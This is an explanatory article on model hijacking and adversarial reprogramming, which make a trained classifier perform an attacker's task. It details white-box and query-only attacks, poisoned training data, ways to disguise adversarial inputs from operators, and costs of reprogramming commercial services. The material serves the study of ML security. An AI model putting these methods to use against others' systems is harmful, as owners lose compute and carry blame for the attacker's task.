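# Model Hijacking and Adversarial Reprogramming

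## What it means to make a trained network do another task

Model hijacking and adversarial reprogramming are attacks that make a trained neural network perform a task the attacker chose instead of the one its owner built it for. For example, a company might run a network that names the animal in a photograph, and an attacker might use it, on the company's computers, to read handwritten digits. The network is then the victim model, naming animals is its original task, and reading digits is the hijacking task.

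The terms "adversarial reprogramming" and "model hijacking" overlap. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) introduced an attack that transforms the victim model's inputs and reinterprets its outputs without changing the model itself. *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Backes and Zhang, 2021) introduced the term "model hijacking" for an attack that corrupts the victim's training data. Some later papers use the term only for attacks of this kind, while others use it for any attack that makes someone else's model perform the attacker's task. The broader sense is more useful because the attacks share a structure whichever stage they target.

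### What a classifier computes

Most victim models in this literature are classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and picks one label from a list its owner fixed before training. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (Cerreta and Costa, 2026) describes a classifier as a function that maps an input to a vector of scores, one per class, and the highest score determines the label.

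The network computes those scores in layers. Each layer takes the numbers that the previous layer produced and combines them using adjustable weights. These intermediate numbers are called features. In an image network, the early features tend to register edges and textures, and the later ones register larger patterns that help to separate the classes. The last layer turns the final features into logits, which are raw scores that can be any real number. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to one. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 1 for "shark", "ostrich" and "teapot" become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the network's answer is "shark".

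An ordinary classifier produces a full set of scores and a top label for any input of the right size, even one that belongs to none of its classes. The scores for the other labels also carry information about the input, so a service that returns all the scores reveals more than one that returns only the top label.

Training sets the network's weights. An algorithm runs labelled examples through the network, uses a loss function to measure how far the scores are from the correct labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Inference is the use of the finished model on new inputs, with the weights fixed. A training-time attack requires influence over the victim's data, training or selection, while an inference-time attack requires only a finished model that the attacker can query or inspect.

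Attackers have different degrees of access to the finished model. In the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge but may still be able to send queries and read the answers. Hijacking papers usually make a simpler distinction, in which a white-box attacker sees the model's weights or internal activations and a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. *SnatchML* (Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024), for instance, classes an attacker who receives the logits as black-box and one who reads the features as white-box. An attacker with the weights can compute the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would move each score, and can use it to improve an input in many small steps. Without the weights, the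 attacker has to find useful changes by repeated queries, or work them out on a different model and hope they carry over.

### Translating in and translating out

The usual way to give a trained network a new task is transfer learning, which keeps most of what the network has learned and retrains some of its weights on examples of the new task. This requires control of the model. An attacker without that control has to leave the network unchanged and instead alter its inputs and reinterpret its outputs.

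Elsayed and colleagues put the idea into one equation. Let f be the victim model and g the hijacking task, so that g(x) is the right answer for an input x of the new task. The attacker looks for two functions, h_f and h_g, such that

h_g(f(h_f(x))) = g(x)

In the equation, h_f first turns x into a valid input for the victim. Then f processes that input as it would any other, and h_g turns the victim's output into an answer to the new task. In practice, the two sides of the equation agree for only some inputs, and the share for which they agree is the victim's accuracy on the hijacking task.

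In one small example, f sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and g counts the white squares in a small image, from one to ten. The function h_f places the small image in the middle of a photograph-sized one and fills the border with a pattern. The attacker computes this pattern, called the adversarial program, in advance and uses the same one for every image. The function h_g is a lookup table that maps the first ten ImageNet labels to the numbers one to ten, so "white shark" means 3 squares and "ostrich" means 10.

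Such a table is a label mapping. The labels it pairs need not be related in meaning. Salem and colleagues pair the first label of one task with the first label of the other, the second with the second, and so on, and require only that the attacker keep the same pairing throughout. Several of the victim's labels can map to the same answer, but each label can map to only one, so a table alone cannot make a ten-class victim distinguish all 26 letters of the alphabet. An attacker who receives the victim's score for every class can avoid this limit, because h_g can then compare whole vectors of scores instead of looking up a single label.

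The equation alone is too permissive. Suppose h_f were a program that counted the squares and then submitted a photograph of a shark whenever it counted three. The equation would hold, but the victim would have contributed nothing to the counting. The attack is interesting only if h_f and h_g take little computation and do not already contain the answer. Elsayed and colleagues require this. Their attacker never computes the desired output for a new input, and at inference only adds a stored pattern and looks up a label, which leaves most of the computation to the victim. *ReproMIA* (2026) similarly defines model reprogramming as using frozen parameters, one transformation that does not vary with the input, and a label mapping. Other attacks use more elaborate translators, which may leave less of the work to the victim.

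Training-time attacks fit the same form, except that the attacker also shapes f. The attacker adds examples of the hijacking task to the training data, labelled according to the label mapping, and the network learns both tasks together. After training, the attacker submits an input, disguised if necessary to resemble the owner's data, and applies the mapping in reverse to the label the network returns.

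### Neighbouring attacks

Three better-known attacks use some of the same means.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a trained model gets it wrong. The attacker may want any error or one particular wrong label, as when a sticker makes a self-driving car react to a stop sign that is not there. Some alterations work on many different images. For example, researchers have built a patch that makes a classifier more likely to answer "toaster" wherever the patch appears.

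In data poisoning, the attacker adds or changes some of the examples that a model learns from. The classic purpose is to reduce the model's accuracy, for instance with mislabelled samples. Hijackers who poison data instead want to preserve accuracy on the original task, since an owner who saw it fall might investigate.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model. The model works normally unless an input contains a trigger, such as a white square in the corner of an image, in which case it returns a label the attacker chose beforehand.

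An adversarial example succeeds if f gives the wrong label for one altered input, and a backdoor succeeds if f gives the same label c for every input that carries the trigger. Hijacking succeeds only if the output follows the attacker's function g(x), whose value changes from input to input and is not known to the attacker in advance. Salem and colleagues treat the backdoor as a special case of hijacking in which the attacker's task is to answer c every time. *Osmosis Distillation* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also separates hijacking from backdoors by method, since its hijacking attack needs no trigger and does not aim to cause misclassification.

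Researchers do not use these terms consistently, however. Cerreta and Costa call their attack a backdoor, although it inserts nothing into the model. By the definitions above, it is inference-time hijacking, because a wrapper around someone else's classifier crafts the inputs and interprets the outputs.

### The harms that the papers name

One harm is parasitic computing, which means using someone else's system for one's own computation. The hijacker avoids the cost of training, hosting and maintaining a model. Elsayed and colleagues imagine an attacker who makes a cloud photo service's image classifier solve captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors, in order to open accounts for sending spam.

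The other is accountability risk, where a model's owner takes the blame for what the model was hijacked to do. Salem and colleagues give the example of a harmless public image classifier that an attacker turns into a face recogniser for pornographic films. The owner's name would then be on an illegal or unethical service. *CAMH* (2024) lists the same two as the main risks of model hijacking.

Ghorbel and colleagues add a case in which the owner is the attacker. An authority or a company buys an emotion-recognition model from a trusted vendor for its security cameras. The buyer can cite the vendor as evidence that it follows the rules, while covertly using the model's internal features to track members of a minority. The people on camera are harmed, and nobody frames the owner. That these scenarios are imaginable does not mean the experiments support them.

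### Older ideas

Parasitic computing predates the attacks on neural networks. In 2001, researchers at the University of Notre Dame got web servers in North America, Europe and Asia to work on a logic problem without their operators' knowledge. They exploited the checksum, a sum that a computer calculates over each incoming message to check that it arrived intact.

Their published example was to find values of 16 true-or-false variables that would satisfy a list of conditions on pairs, such as "exactly one of these two is true" or "both are true". Adding two binary digits tests such a condition, because the sum is 1 if exactly one is true and 2 if both are. The researchers packed each candidate solution into a message and attached a checksum that would match only if every condition held. The receiving computer did its routine checksum addition and dropped any message that failed. A message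 that passed went on to the web server software, which found no valid request in it and returned an error page, so an error page meant that the candidate was a solution.

This scheme already contains both translations, since it encodes the input and reinterprets the output. It was an inefficient way to steal computation because sending and receiving a message took far more machine work than the addition it obtained. The researchers offered it only as a proof of concept.

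The second precursor comes from research on software exploits. *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) describes how crafted inputs can turn part of a program into a "weird machine", an unintended computer that the attacker programs through those inputs. In a buffer overflow, the classic case, an overlong input spills out of the memory reserved for it and overwrites the address to which the program will return next, so the program's own code for copying and returning carries out the attacker's instructions. Later attackers chained together many such fragments of the program's code, and writing an exploit came to resemble programming in a strange assembly language. Bratus and colleagues regard a working exploit as a constructive proof that the target can perform a computation people had thought it incapable of.

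Much the same is true of a network that labels animals and is made to count squares. Elsayed and colleagues cite both precedents but note that the second comparison is limited, because an adversarial program operates only within the neural network and gives the attacker no access to the host computer.

### The line of descent

- **2018.** Elsayed and colleagues reprogram image classifiers with a pattern added to the input.
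- **2021.** Salem and colleagues move the attack into training, with poisoned data that resemble the owner's.
- **2024.** Ghorbel and colleagues drop the need for training access and use what a deployed model has already learned. *CAMH* takes on hijacking tasks with more classes than the original task.
- **2026.** Shi and colleagues hide a hijacking task in a very small synthetic training set. *ReproMIA* turns reprogramming into a tool for finding out whether a given record was in a model's training data. Cerreta and Costa search for input transformations using nothing but queries to a finished classifier.

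## Adversarial programs added to the input

Elsayed and colleagues attacked six publicly available image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet. They assumed an attacker with white-box access, who could compute gradients through the networks but could not change them. The whole attack therefore had to fit into the pixels around a small picture.

### Building the adversarial image

Suppose the hijacking task is to read a handwritten digit 28 pixels wide, and the victim accepts colour images 299 pixels wide. Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, and the victim expects every value to lie between −1 and 1. The attacker places the digit in the middle of a blank 299×299 image, called X̃. The remaining space holds the adversarial program, P:

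P = tanh(W ⊙ M)

W is an array of 299 × 299 × 3 adjustable numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. M is a mask of the same size, with 0 in the central region and 1 everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so the mask sets the part of W that would fall on the digit to 0. The tanh function leaves 0 unchanged and maps every number into the range from −1 to 1; for example, 0.5 becomes about 0.46 and 3 becomes about 0.995. W can therefore take any value during training while P remains a valid image.

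The attacker submits the sum of the two:

X_adv = X̃ + P

P is zero in the middle and X̃ is zero everywhere else, so adding them puts a frame around the digit. The mask is optional. Elsayed and colleagues used it only to make the program easier to look at.

The attacker fixes the output lookup table before training. The first ten ImageNet labels stand for the numbers one to ten in the counting task and for the ten digits here.

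### Training the program

To find W, the attacker minimises a loss:

Ŵ = argmin over W of [ −log Pr(h_g(y_adv) | X_adv) + λ‖W‖² ]

Here y_adv is the right answer on the hijacking task, and h_g(y_adv) is the ImageNet label that stands for it. (The equation in the previous section used the lookup table h_g in the opposite direction, to turn the victim's label into an answer.) For a picture with three squares, Pr is the probability that the victim assigns to "white shark". If that probability is 0.001, the average over 1,000 labels, the first term is about 6.9. The term falls to 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and to 0.01 at 0.99. Softmax shares the probability among all 1,000 labels, so the program has to raise the correct label above the nine others in the table and the 990 labels that have no meaning in the new task.

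The second term is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in W, multiplied by a small constant λ (0.01 or 0.05 in these experiments). It penalizes large values and so reduces overfitting, in which a program fits quirks in its training examples and fails on new ones.

At each training step, the attacker puts a batch of labelled small images into the current frame, runs them through the victim network and computes the loss. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients layer by layer, then shows how a small change in each entry of W would affect the loss. An optimiser called Adam uses these gradients to adjust W, while the network's weights, which ordinary training would adjust, stay fixed.

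Once training ends, each query requires only an addition and a table lookup from the attacker. Training takes far more computation. To make the Inception V3 network read digits, Elsayed and colleagues ran 60,000 steps of 400 images each, or 24 million images. For a harder task with small photographs, they ran 90 million. Each image required a forward and a backward pass through the network, all on the attacker's own hardware. For the harder task, the attacker would therefore have to submit more than 90 million photographs before the victim had done as much computation as the attacker did in training.

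A less thorough attacker could use far less computation. The blog post *Exploring Adversarial Reprogramming* (July 2018) describes a replication on ResNet-18, a smaller network. Its program classified digits with 96.8% accuracy after around 20 passes through the training set, or about 1.2 million images in total. That is still a lot of computation for a task that a small purpose-built network does well.

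### Counting squares

The counting task used images 36 pixels wide. Each white square was 9 pixels wide, including its black outline, so the squares fit on a four-by-four grid. Every image had between one and ten squares at random positions on the grid.

The full image has 299 × 299 = 89,401 pixels, and the small image takes up 36 × 36 = 1,296 of them. That leaves 88,105 pixels for the frame. Each of these has three colour values, so the program has 264,315 adjustable values.

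Elsayed and colleagues trained one program for each of the six networks and tested it on 100,000 randomly generated images. The networks gave the right count for 97.6% to 99.99% of the images, compared with 10% expected from guessing.

These scores are less impressive than they look because the task has very few possible images. One square can go in 16 places, two squares in 120 arrangements and eight squares in 12,870. In total, one to ten squares can form 58,650 different images, fewer than the 100,000 in the test. Training on Inception V3 used 20 million images, or about 340 for each possible image. The program also has more than four adjustable values per possible image. The counting score therefore cannot show that a program works on arrangements it wasn't trained on.

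The experiment shows only that a fixed border can make ten labels for fish and birds track a quantity unrelated to those animals, though this is still surprising. It does not show that the programs memorised the images. Because the squares are identical and never overlap, the picture's total brightness is enough to give the count, so a network could get nearly every answer right without picking out a single square.

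### Digits and small photographs

The other two tasks, MNIST and CIFAR-10, came with separate test sets, so they can show whether a program generalises. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs, 32 pixels wide, of ten kinds of object and animal, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks.

The victim networks belong to two families of convolutional network, Inception and ResNet. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, so it applies the same weights at every position. The table lists the accuracy, in per cent, that Elsayed and colleagues report for each reprogrammed network.

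| Victim model | Counting squares | MNIST, test set | CIFAR-10, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.93 | 97.53 | 69.11 |
| Inception V4 | 99.99 | 96.46 | 66.83 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.94 | 97.44 | 67.19 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.63 | 95.34 | 62.10 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.43 | 96.64 | 63.01 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.66 | 94.96 | 58.58 |

The digit result is the best evidence in the paper that reprogramming produces a working classifier. Inception V3 scored 97.8% on the digits used to train its program and 97.5% on new ones, and ResNet V2 152 did slightly better on new digits than on its training digits. A program that had memorised its examples would have done much worse on new digits. Most of the same networks did far worse with random weights instead of trained ones, while shuffling the digits' pixels made little difference.

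On CIFAR-10 the gap between old and new images was wider. Inception V3 fell from 73.1% in training to 69.1% in the test.

Elsayed and colleagues call the CIFAR-10 accuracy moderate and compare it with that of a typical fully connected network, in which every unit takes input from every pixel and the design ignores which pixels are neighbours. The accuracy of 59 to 69% is well above the 10% expected from guessing, but convolutional networks trained directly on CIFAR-10 were already scoring above 95% by 2018. The victim networks were also convolutional and had been trained on over a million photographs, so a score this low on ten easy categories means that most of their ability went unused.

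Elsayed and colleagues could not say why. Perhaps no border could have done better, or perhaps the training failed to find one that could.

### How much of the shortfall came from the lookup table

Accuracy depends partly on how the network's output labels are mapped to the new task's categories. *Exploring Adversarial Reprogramming*, a replication, first assigned ten ImageNet labels arbitrarily to the CIFAR-10 categories and reached 61.8% accuracy with ResNet-18. It then ran the CIFAR-10 training photographs through the network without a program and assigned each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels to the category whose pictures received it most often. For example, "goldfish" would mean bird if bird pictures received that label more often than pictures from any other category. This mapping raised accuracy to 67.6% in fewer than half as many passes through the data. The post concedes that this is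 hardly an attack any more, since a network that labels a truck "trailer truck" is doing its original job.

Researchers later also used the technique to adapt models for legitimate purposes. The survey *Neural Network Reprogrammability* (2025) traces how adversarial manipulation grew into a set of tools for adapting trained models with few resources. Much of the recent evidence on what the program contributes comes from these legitimate uses, usually called visual reprogramming.

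In *You Only Reprogram Once*, Li, Ansari and colleagues (2026) asked how much can be learned about a new task from a frozen network's outputs before anyone trains a program. They ran the new task's labelled images through the network once and recorded all 1,000 output scores for each image. From these they computed each new class's average score vector and how the scores vary together within a class. A standard statistical formula turns these into a weighted sum of the 1,000 scores for each new class, and the class with the largest sum is the prediction. The method requires no trained border and no access to the network's weights.

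On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 reached 86.2% this way, compared with 63.0% for the 2018 method, a trained border with a random lookup table. Li and colleagues had also enlarged the small photographs, which probably helped. But in another of their comparisons, where every method enlarged the images, the full scores with no trained program still reached 86.9%, against 68.9% for a trained program with a one-to-one table. They took the older methods' scores from an earlier paper and did not rerun them, so small differences deserve little weight, but this gap is large.

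So the modest CIFAR-10 result of 2018 reflects the limits of the lookup table more than those of the network. The table uses only ten of the victim's 1,000 labels, which discards most of the information the output contains about a photograph. The comparison also bears on the question Elsayed and colleagues left open. A weighted sum of the same form, trained together with a program for 200 passes, reached only 71.7%. Since 86.9% was possible with the frozen network and no trained program, the long training evidently missed a much better solution.

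The learned program still matters when the new task is unlike the old one. SVHN contains house-number digits cut from street photographs, and ImageNet has no digit classes. On SVHN, the scores alone gave 60.6% accuracy, and 20 passes of program training raised this to 84.7%. CIFAR-10 instead contains animals and vehicles, which ImageNet already covers.

The fuller reading requires a victim that returns all its scores, whereas the lookup table needs only the top label. It also shifts some of the computation to the attacker, who now does about 10,000 multiplications per image. That is far fewer than the billions inside the network, but the translation is now itself a small trained classifier.

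### Why the victim has to be nonlinear

An adversarial program is a constant added to every input. Each unit in the network's first layer multiplies its inputs by weights w and adds a fixed number, its bias. If the attacker adds a program p to an input x, the weighted sum becomes w·(x + p), which equals w·x + w·p. The term w·p is the same for every x, so adding a program is equivalent to changing the first layer's biases without changing any weights.

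Elsayed and colleagues argue that this can never reprogram a linear model, meaning one that only multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results. Let the input x have weight 2 and the program θ have weight 3:

score = 2x + 3θ

The model answers "yes" if the score is above zero. With θ = 0, it answers "yes" for every x above 0. With θ = −1, the cut-off moves to 1.5, and with θ = 1 it moves to −1.5. An attacker can therefore push the model towards "yes" or "no" but cannot change how x affects the score, because raising x by 1 adds 2 whatever the program is.

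With a single input, this restriction still allows every task that consists of one cut-off, because the attacker can move the cut-off anywhere and can swap "yes" and "no" in the lookup table. The restriction becomes serious with two pixels. Suppose the score is x₁ + x₂ + 3θ, so the victim tests the pixels' total brightness, and the attacker wants to know whether the first pixel alone is bright. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) need different answers, but they receive equal scores under any given program, so no lookup table can separate them.

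Now put a nonlinear step between the pixels and the score. The commonest is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Consider a very small network with pixel values between 0 and 1:

score = ReLU(x₁ + θ) + ReLU(x₂ − θ)

With θ = 0, the score is x₁ + x₂, the total brightness as before. With θ = 1, the second term is always zero and the score becomes x₁ + 1. With θ = −1, the first term is always zero and the score becomes x₂ + 1. Changing this one added number switches the network from summing the two pixels to measuring either pixel alone. Without the ReLUs, the two θs would cancel and the program would have no effect.

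In *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, Englert and Lazić (2022) used the same mechanism to prove that reprogramming can work on networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and random weights. Their hijacking task is to tell apart two opposite patterns of plus and minus values after noise has flipped many of the signs. Some hidden units push the output in the right direction and others in the wrong one. The program leaves the biases of the helpful units at zero and gives every unhelpful unit a large negative bias, which reduces its contribution. If the layer has no more units than the input has values, the attacker can set all these biases independently with a single program. Accuracy then comes arbitrarily close to 100% as the input grows, within limits on the noise and the size of the network.

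In the 2018 experiments, the frame and the small image occupy different pixels, and a first-layer filter over the centre covers none of the frame. The two can therefore interact only along their border and in later layers, whose units draw on wider areas of the image.

The argument also distinguishes reprogramming from ordinary adversarial examples. An attacker can often make a network give a wrong answer by treating it as approximately linear and pushing the score across a boundary. Reprogramming depends on the network's nonlinear behaviour, which that approximation leaves out. However, the limit applies only to the program. The weighted sums that Li and colleagues fit to a victim's scores can change the task by themselves, and would do so even for a linear victim with enough outputs.

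### Hiding the program

The attacker chooses which images to submit, so a conspicuous frame reveals the attack only if someone inspects the uploads. Elsayed and colleagues still tested how far they could hide it. They used Inception V3 and the digit task, on which an unrestricted program had scored 97.5%.

An attacker can make the program much smaller with little loss of accuracy, at least for digits. In the conference version of the paper by Elsayed and colleagues, a program covering 55% of the pixels gave 96% accuracy and one covering 24% gave 95%. At 5% of the pixels, accuracy fell to 83%.

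An attacker can also make the program fainter. Elsayed and colleagues limited the program's change to any pixel to 10% of the value range or less. This made the pattern almost invisible, while the digit remained easy to see.

The last experiment hid the digit as well:

P_X = α · tanh(shuffle(X̃) + W ⊙ shuffle(M))

X_adv = clip(X_ImageNet + P_X)

The shuffle rearranges every digit's pixels in the same order, which makes the digits unrecognisable. The same shuffle applies to the mask, so the program stays off the pixels that carry the digit. The factor α scales the digit and program down to a small fraction of the normal range. The attacker adds this faint pattern to an ordinary ImageNet photograph, and the clip function keeps the pixel values within the legal range. The result looks like the original photograph, but the network's label still indicates the digit.

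Accuracy at reading digits ranged from 77% to 96% across the faint and fully hidden versions. The lower figure means nearly one answer in four was wrong.

The disguise works on a person who looks at one picture, but every digit uses the same photograph. An attacker with 10,000 digits to read would upload 10,000 near-copies of it, and an operator who compared the uploads from one account would almost certainly notice. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that a better choice of photograph and a more complex scheme might make the attack harder to detect.

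### From digits to captchas

The experiments support the claim that someone with the weights of an ImageNet classifier can compute a border that makes it sort small, centred images into ten new classes, with high accuracy for digits and moderate accuracy for photographs. Training the classifier to withstand ordinary adversarial examples barely reduced its accuracy on the digits.

The captcha attack on a cloud photo service goes well beyond these experiments, and nobody had carried it out. Such a service does not publish its weights, and a program computed on a different network is unlikely to work on it. When *Exploring Adversarial Reprogramming* applied a program made for ResNet-18 to AlexNet, an older network, AlexNet classified almost every digit as "jigsaw puzzle". A phone photograph of a working adversarial image got the same label from the network it was made for, which suggests that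 the pattern does not survive much distortion. A text captcha also contains several warped characters in a row, while the experiments covered one clean digit at a time.

Shepherd, who reviewed this line of work for the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, notes that Elsayed and colleagues defended their method's simplicity to the conference's reviewers, writing that "one can perform this attack with ease". The attack is easy for anyone with the weights, and several people have published working versions even though the team released no code. But an attacker who has the weights can also run the network on their own hardware and retrain it normally, so they would hijack someone else's copy only to use the owner's hardware or name. The captcha scenario needs an attack that works through queries alone, which other researchers developed later.

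Elsayed and colleagues also speculated about recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry information from each step to the next. Some recurrent networks with memory are Turing complete, meaning they can in principle carry out any computation. An attacker would need inputs that trigger a few simple operations: add one to a counter, subtract one, and, if the counter is zero, change which part of the input the network attends to. Chained together, these operations would amount to a general-purpose computer inside the victim network. Elsayed and colleagues also mention turning AI assistants into spies or spam bots, but they tested neither idea.

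There are good reasons to doubt that Turing completeness makes a trained network open to attack. The theoretical result shows only that suitable weights exist, and a network trained to sort film reviews may contain nothing that works as a counter. Errors also accumulate. If each operation succeeded 99% of the time, a sequence of 100 would run correctly only about 37% of the time.

An adversarial program that adds numbers to the input suits pixels, which can change by any small amount, but not words. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018) therefore used a learned substitution of symbols instead, and reprogrammed recurrent text classifiers, among others. In *Cross-Domain Adversarial Reprogramming of a Recurrent Neural Network*, Proca, Banburski and Poggio tried to make a recurrent text classifier sort images. In both cases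 the hijacking task is another classification task, which is much less ambitious than the chained counter operations of the conjecture.

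## Reprogramming text models, closed services and other kinds of data

The 2018 attack on image classifiers needed inputs that can change by small amounts, which rules out words. It also needed the victim model's weights, which companies that sell access to a model usually keep private. By 2021, researchers had found ways around both problems. Their work also helped turn reprogramming into an ordinary engineering method, which makes it harder to say when reprogramming is an attack.

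### Swapping words instead of adding noise

A text classifier reads tokens (words or single characters) and looks each one up in a fixed vocabulary. If "city" is entry 310 and "who" is entry 311, no token lies between them, so an attacker cannot gradually change one into the other. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* therefore replaces the added pattern with a learned table that maps each token of the hijacking task to one in the victim's vocabulary.

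Swapping each token without regard to its neighbours worked poorly, so the program looks at five tokens at a time, from two places before the current position i to two places after it. For each token in each of the five places, the table θ holds a score for every word in the victim's vocabulary. The program adds up the five lists of scores, converts the totals into probabilities and draws a word:

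h_i = θ[0, t_(i+2)] + θ[1, t_(i+1)] + … + θ[4, t_(i−2)]

π_i = softmax(h_i)

Here t is the original sequence, and the new word s_i is a random draw from π_i.

In one experiment, the victim classified questions by the type of answer they ask for, such as a person or a place, and the hijacking task was to identify a surname's origin from its letters. For "Murphy", the program produced a meaningless string that included "world", "city" and "university". The victim classified the string as a question about a location, which the label mapping converted to Scottish. The program had learned to produce words that the victim associates with each of its classes.

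Even an attacker who has the weights cannot pass gradients through the random draw. During training, the attacker instead feeds the victim model a weighted blend of words and gradually sharpens the blend until it is almost a single word.

### Training on right and wrong answers

The black-box version needs only the victim's labels. It treats the table as a policy, which in reinforcement learning is a rule that chooses actions with certain probabilities. For each training example, the program draws a sequence of words and submits it. The reward r is +1 if the victim's label stands for the right answer and −1 if it does not. An algorithm called REINFORCE then changes the table in the direction

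r × (sum over i of ∇ log π_i(s_i))

This makes the chosen words more likely after a right answer and less likely after a wrong one, without using the victim's gradient. Suppose the program can choose only between "city", with probability 0.2, and "who", with probability 0.8, and it draws "city". With a step size of 1, a right answer raises the probability of "city" to about 0.55, and a wrong answer lowers it to about 0.05.

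One reward covers the whole sequence, so a useless word becomes more probable whenever it appears in a successful sequence. Only averaging over many sequences corrects this, and the training needed careful tuning. The attacker also has to know the victim's vocabulary, which some services do not disclose.

The victims in the experiments were two types of recurrent network, one of which reads text in both directions, and a convolutional network. Each victim was originally trained to sort surnames into 18 languages, questions into six types, or film reviews into positive and negative. The table gives the range of test accuracy across victims, in per cent.

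| Hijacking task | Small one-layer classifier | Victim's labels only | With victim's weights | Untrained victim, with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surnames, 5 origins | 71.5 | 81.0–93.5 | 97.0–99.7 | 44.3–93.1 |
| Questions, 6 types | 83.8 | 68.6–95.0 | 95.2–97.6 | 28.2–80.0 |
| Arabic tweets, positive or negative | 74.8 | 73.5–84.0 | 83.5–88.3 | 50.0–84.3 |

With the weights, reprogramming came close to networks trained directly for these tasks. With labels alone, the results depended heavily on the victim.

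The small classifier is used to check whether the translator might be doing the task by itself. For a film-review victim with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and tweets with a vocabulary of 955, the translator's full table has 5 × 955 × 10,000 entries, or almost 48 million. The one-layer classifier uses the same five-token window without the victim. White-box reprogramming beat it every time, which suggests that the victim contributes. The labels-only attack did worse than the classifier in three of 15 cases.

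The victim's training does not always matter much either. On the Arabic tweets, a convolutional network trained on film reviews reached 87.0% accuracy, against 84.3% for an untrained one, a difference of 11 tweets in a test set of 400.

### Estimating a gradient from queries

Images allow a different black-box method, because an attacker can change the program slightly and see how the victim's scores respond. Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, kept the frame of the 2018 attack and replaced the exact gradient with an estimate. Let f(W) be the loss for a program with adjustable values W. The attacker picks a random direction U of length 1, moves W a small distance β along it and measures the change in loss:

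g = d × [f(W + βU) − f(W)] / β × U

The fraction is the slope of the loss in direction U. The factor d, the number of values in W, compensates for one random direction capturing only a small part of the gradient on average. The attacker repeats this for q directions and averages the results.

Suppose W has two values and the true gradient is (3, 1). In direction (0.6, 0.8) the slope is 2.6, which gives an estimate of (3.12, 4.16). In direction (0.8, −0.6) the slope is 1.8, which gives (2.88, −2.16). Both estimates are poor, but their average is exactly (3, 1) because the directions are perpendicular and W has only two values. In a 299-pixel-wide image, the frame around a 200-pixel-wide picture has about 148,000 values. Tsai and colleagues used between 15 and 65 directions in most experiments, so each estimate is very rough. Training works only because the errors partly cancel over many steps.

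Each training image requires q + 1 queries per step, one for the current program and one for each of the q directions. The service also has to return scores, because the top label would usually stay the same after such a small change to the program.

Tsai and colleagues also changed the label mapping, assigning several source labels to each new class instead of one and averaging their scores. For example, the score for "autism" could be the mean of the scores for tench, goldfish and hammerhead. Choosing the labels by frequency, much as the ResNet-18 replication had done, added another three to five percentage points compared with choosing them at random.

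They tested the method on medical images, where labelled examples are scarce. One task was to recognise autism from maps of correlated activity between brain regions, using data from 503 people with autism and 531 without. A reprogrammed ResNet 50, trained through queries alone, reached 70.3% accuracy, against 73.0% with access to the weights. The same network reached 79.3% at grading diabetic eye disease and 81.7% at distinguishing seven types of skin lesion, both within about a percentage point of the result with access to the weights.

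So the rough gradients reduced accuracy only slightly. The claim that reprogramming beats fine-tuning is weaker. Fine-tuning scored only 52.9% on the autism task, barely better than guessing, but an earlier method designed for these brain maps had reached 69.4%, so the data were evidently sufficient to learn from and the fine-tuning was probably poor. Reprogramming beat the earlier method by less than one percentage point.

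### What it costs to reprogram a service

Tsai and colleagues then tried commercial services. Clarifai sold one classifier that detects nudity and another, for content moderation, that sorts images into five classes, including "gore", "drugs" and "safe". Microsoft's Custom Vision trains a classifier on a customer's images without revealing the model, and the team used it to build a traffic-sign classifier.

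| Victim service | New task | Queries | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai nudity detector | Autism | 24,000 | 65.7% | $23.20 |
| Clarifai moderation | Autism | 23,800 | 67.3% | $23.04 |
| Clarifai moderation | Diabetic eye disease | 26,400 | 72.8% | $31.68 |
| Microsoft traffic signs | Autism | 10,230 | 67.8% | $20.46 |

These are the first results in this line of work to support the idea that an attacker could reprogram someone else's cloud service, at least for Clarifai, since the team had ordered the Microsoft model for itself. The sums are small because the training was short. The Microsoft run used 930 training images with 11 queries for each, which comes to exactly 10,230 queries, or one pass through the data.

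Longer training can be far more expensive. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*, ran this method and a successor called BlackVIP on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions. Sorting photographs of 102 kinds of flower took about 100 million calls and more than 32 hours. At the tenth of a cent per call that Clarifai charged in 2020, those calls would have cost about $100,000. The two methods reached 71.0% and 70.6% accuracy, slightly below the 71.3% that CLIP scored when given only the names of the flowers.

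Reprogramming helped much more on tasks that CLIP did badly. On satellite photographs, Tsai and colleagues' method raised accuracy from 47.9% to 77.3%. But on GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, BlackVIP gained only 0.7 points. Zhang and colleagues think such models hardly react to the small changes these methods use to estimate a gradient.

Their alternative sends each training image to the service once. It trains a single layer on top of a public network to imitate the service's answers, then reprograms that local copy with exact gradients. This reached 86.6% on the flowers with around a thousand calls, and the gain on GPT-4o was 27.8 points. After training, the classifier runs without calling the service. This makes it a better option than parasitic computing for anyone who mainly wants a cheap classifier and can run a modest network.

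### Sentences and DNA as pictures

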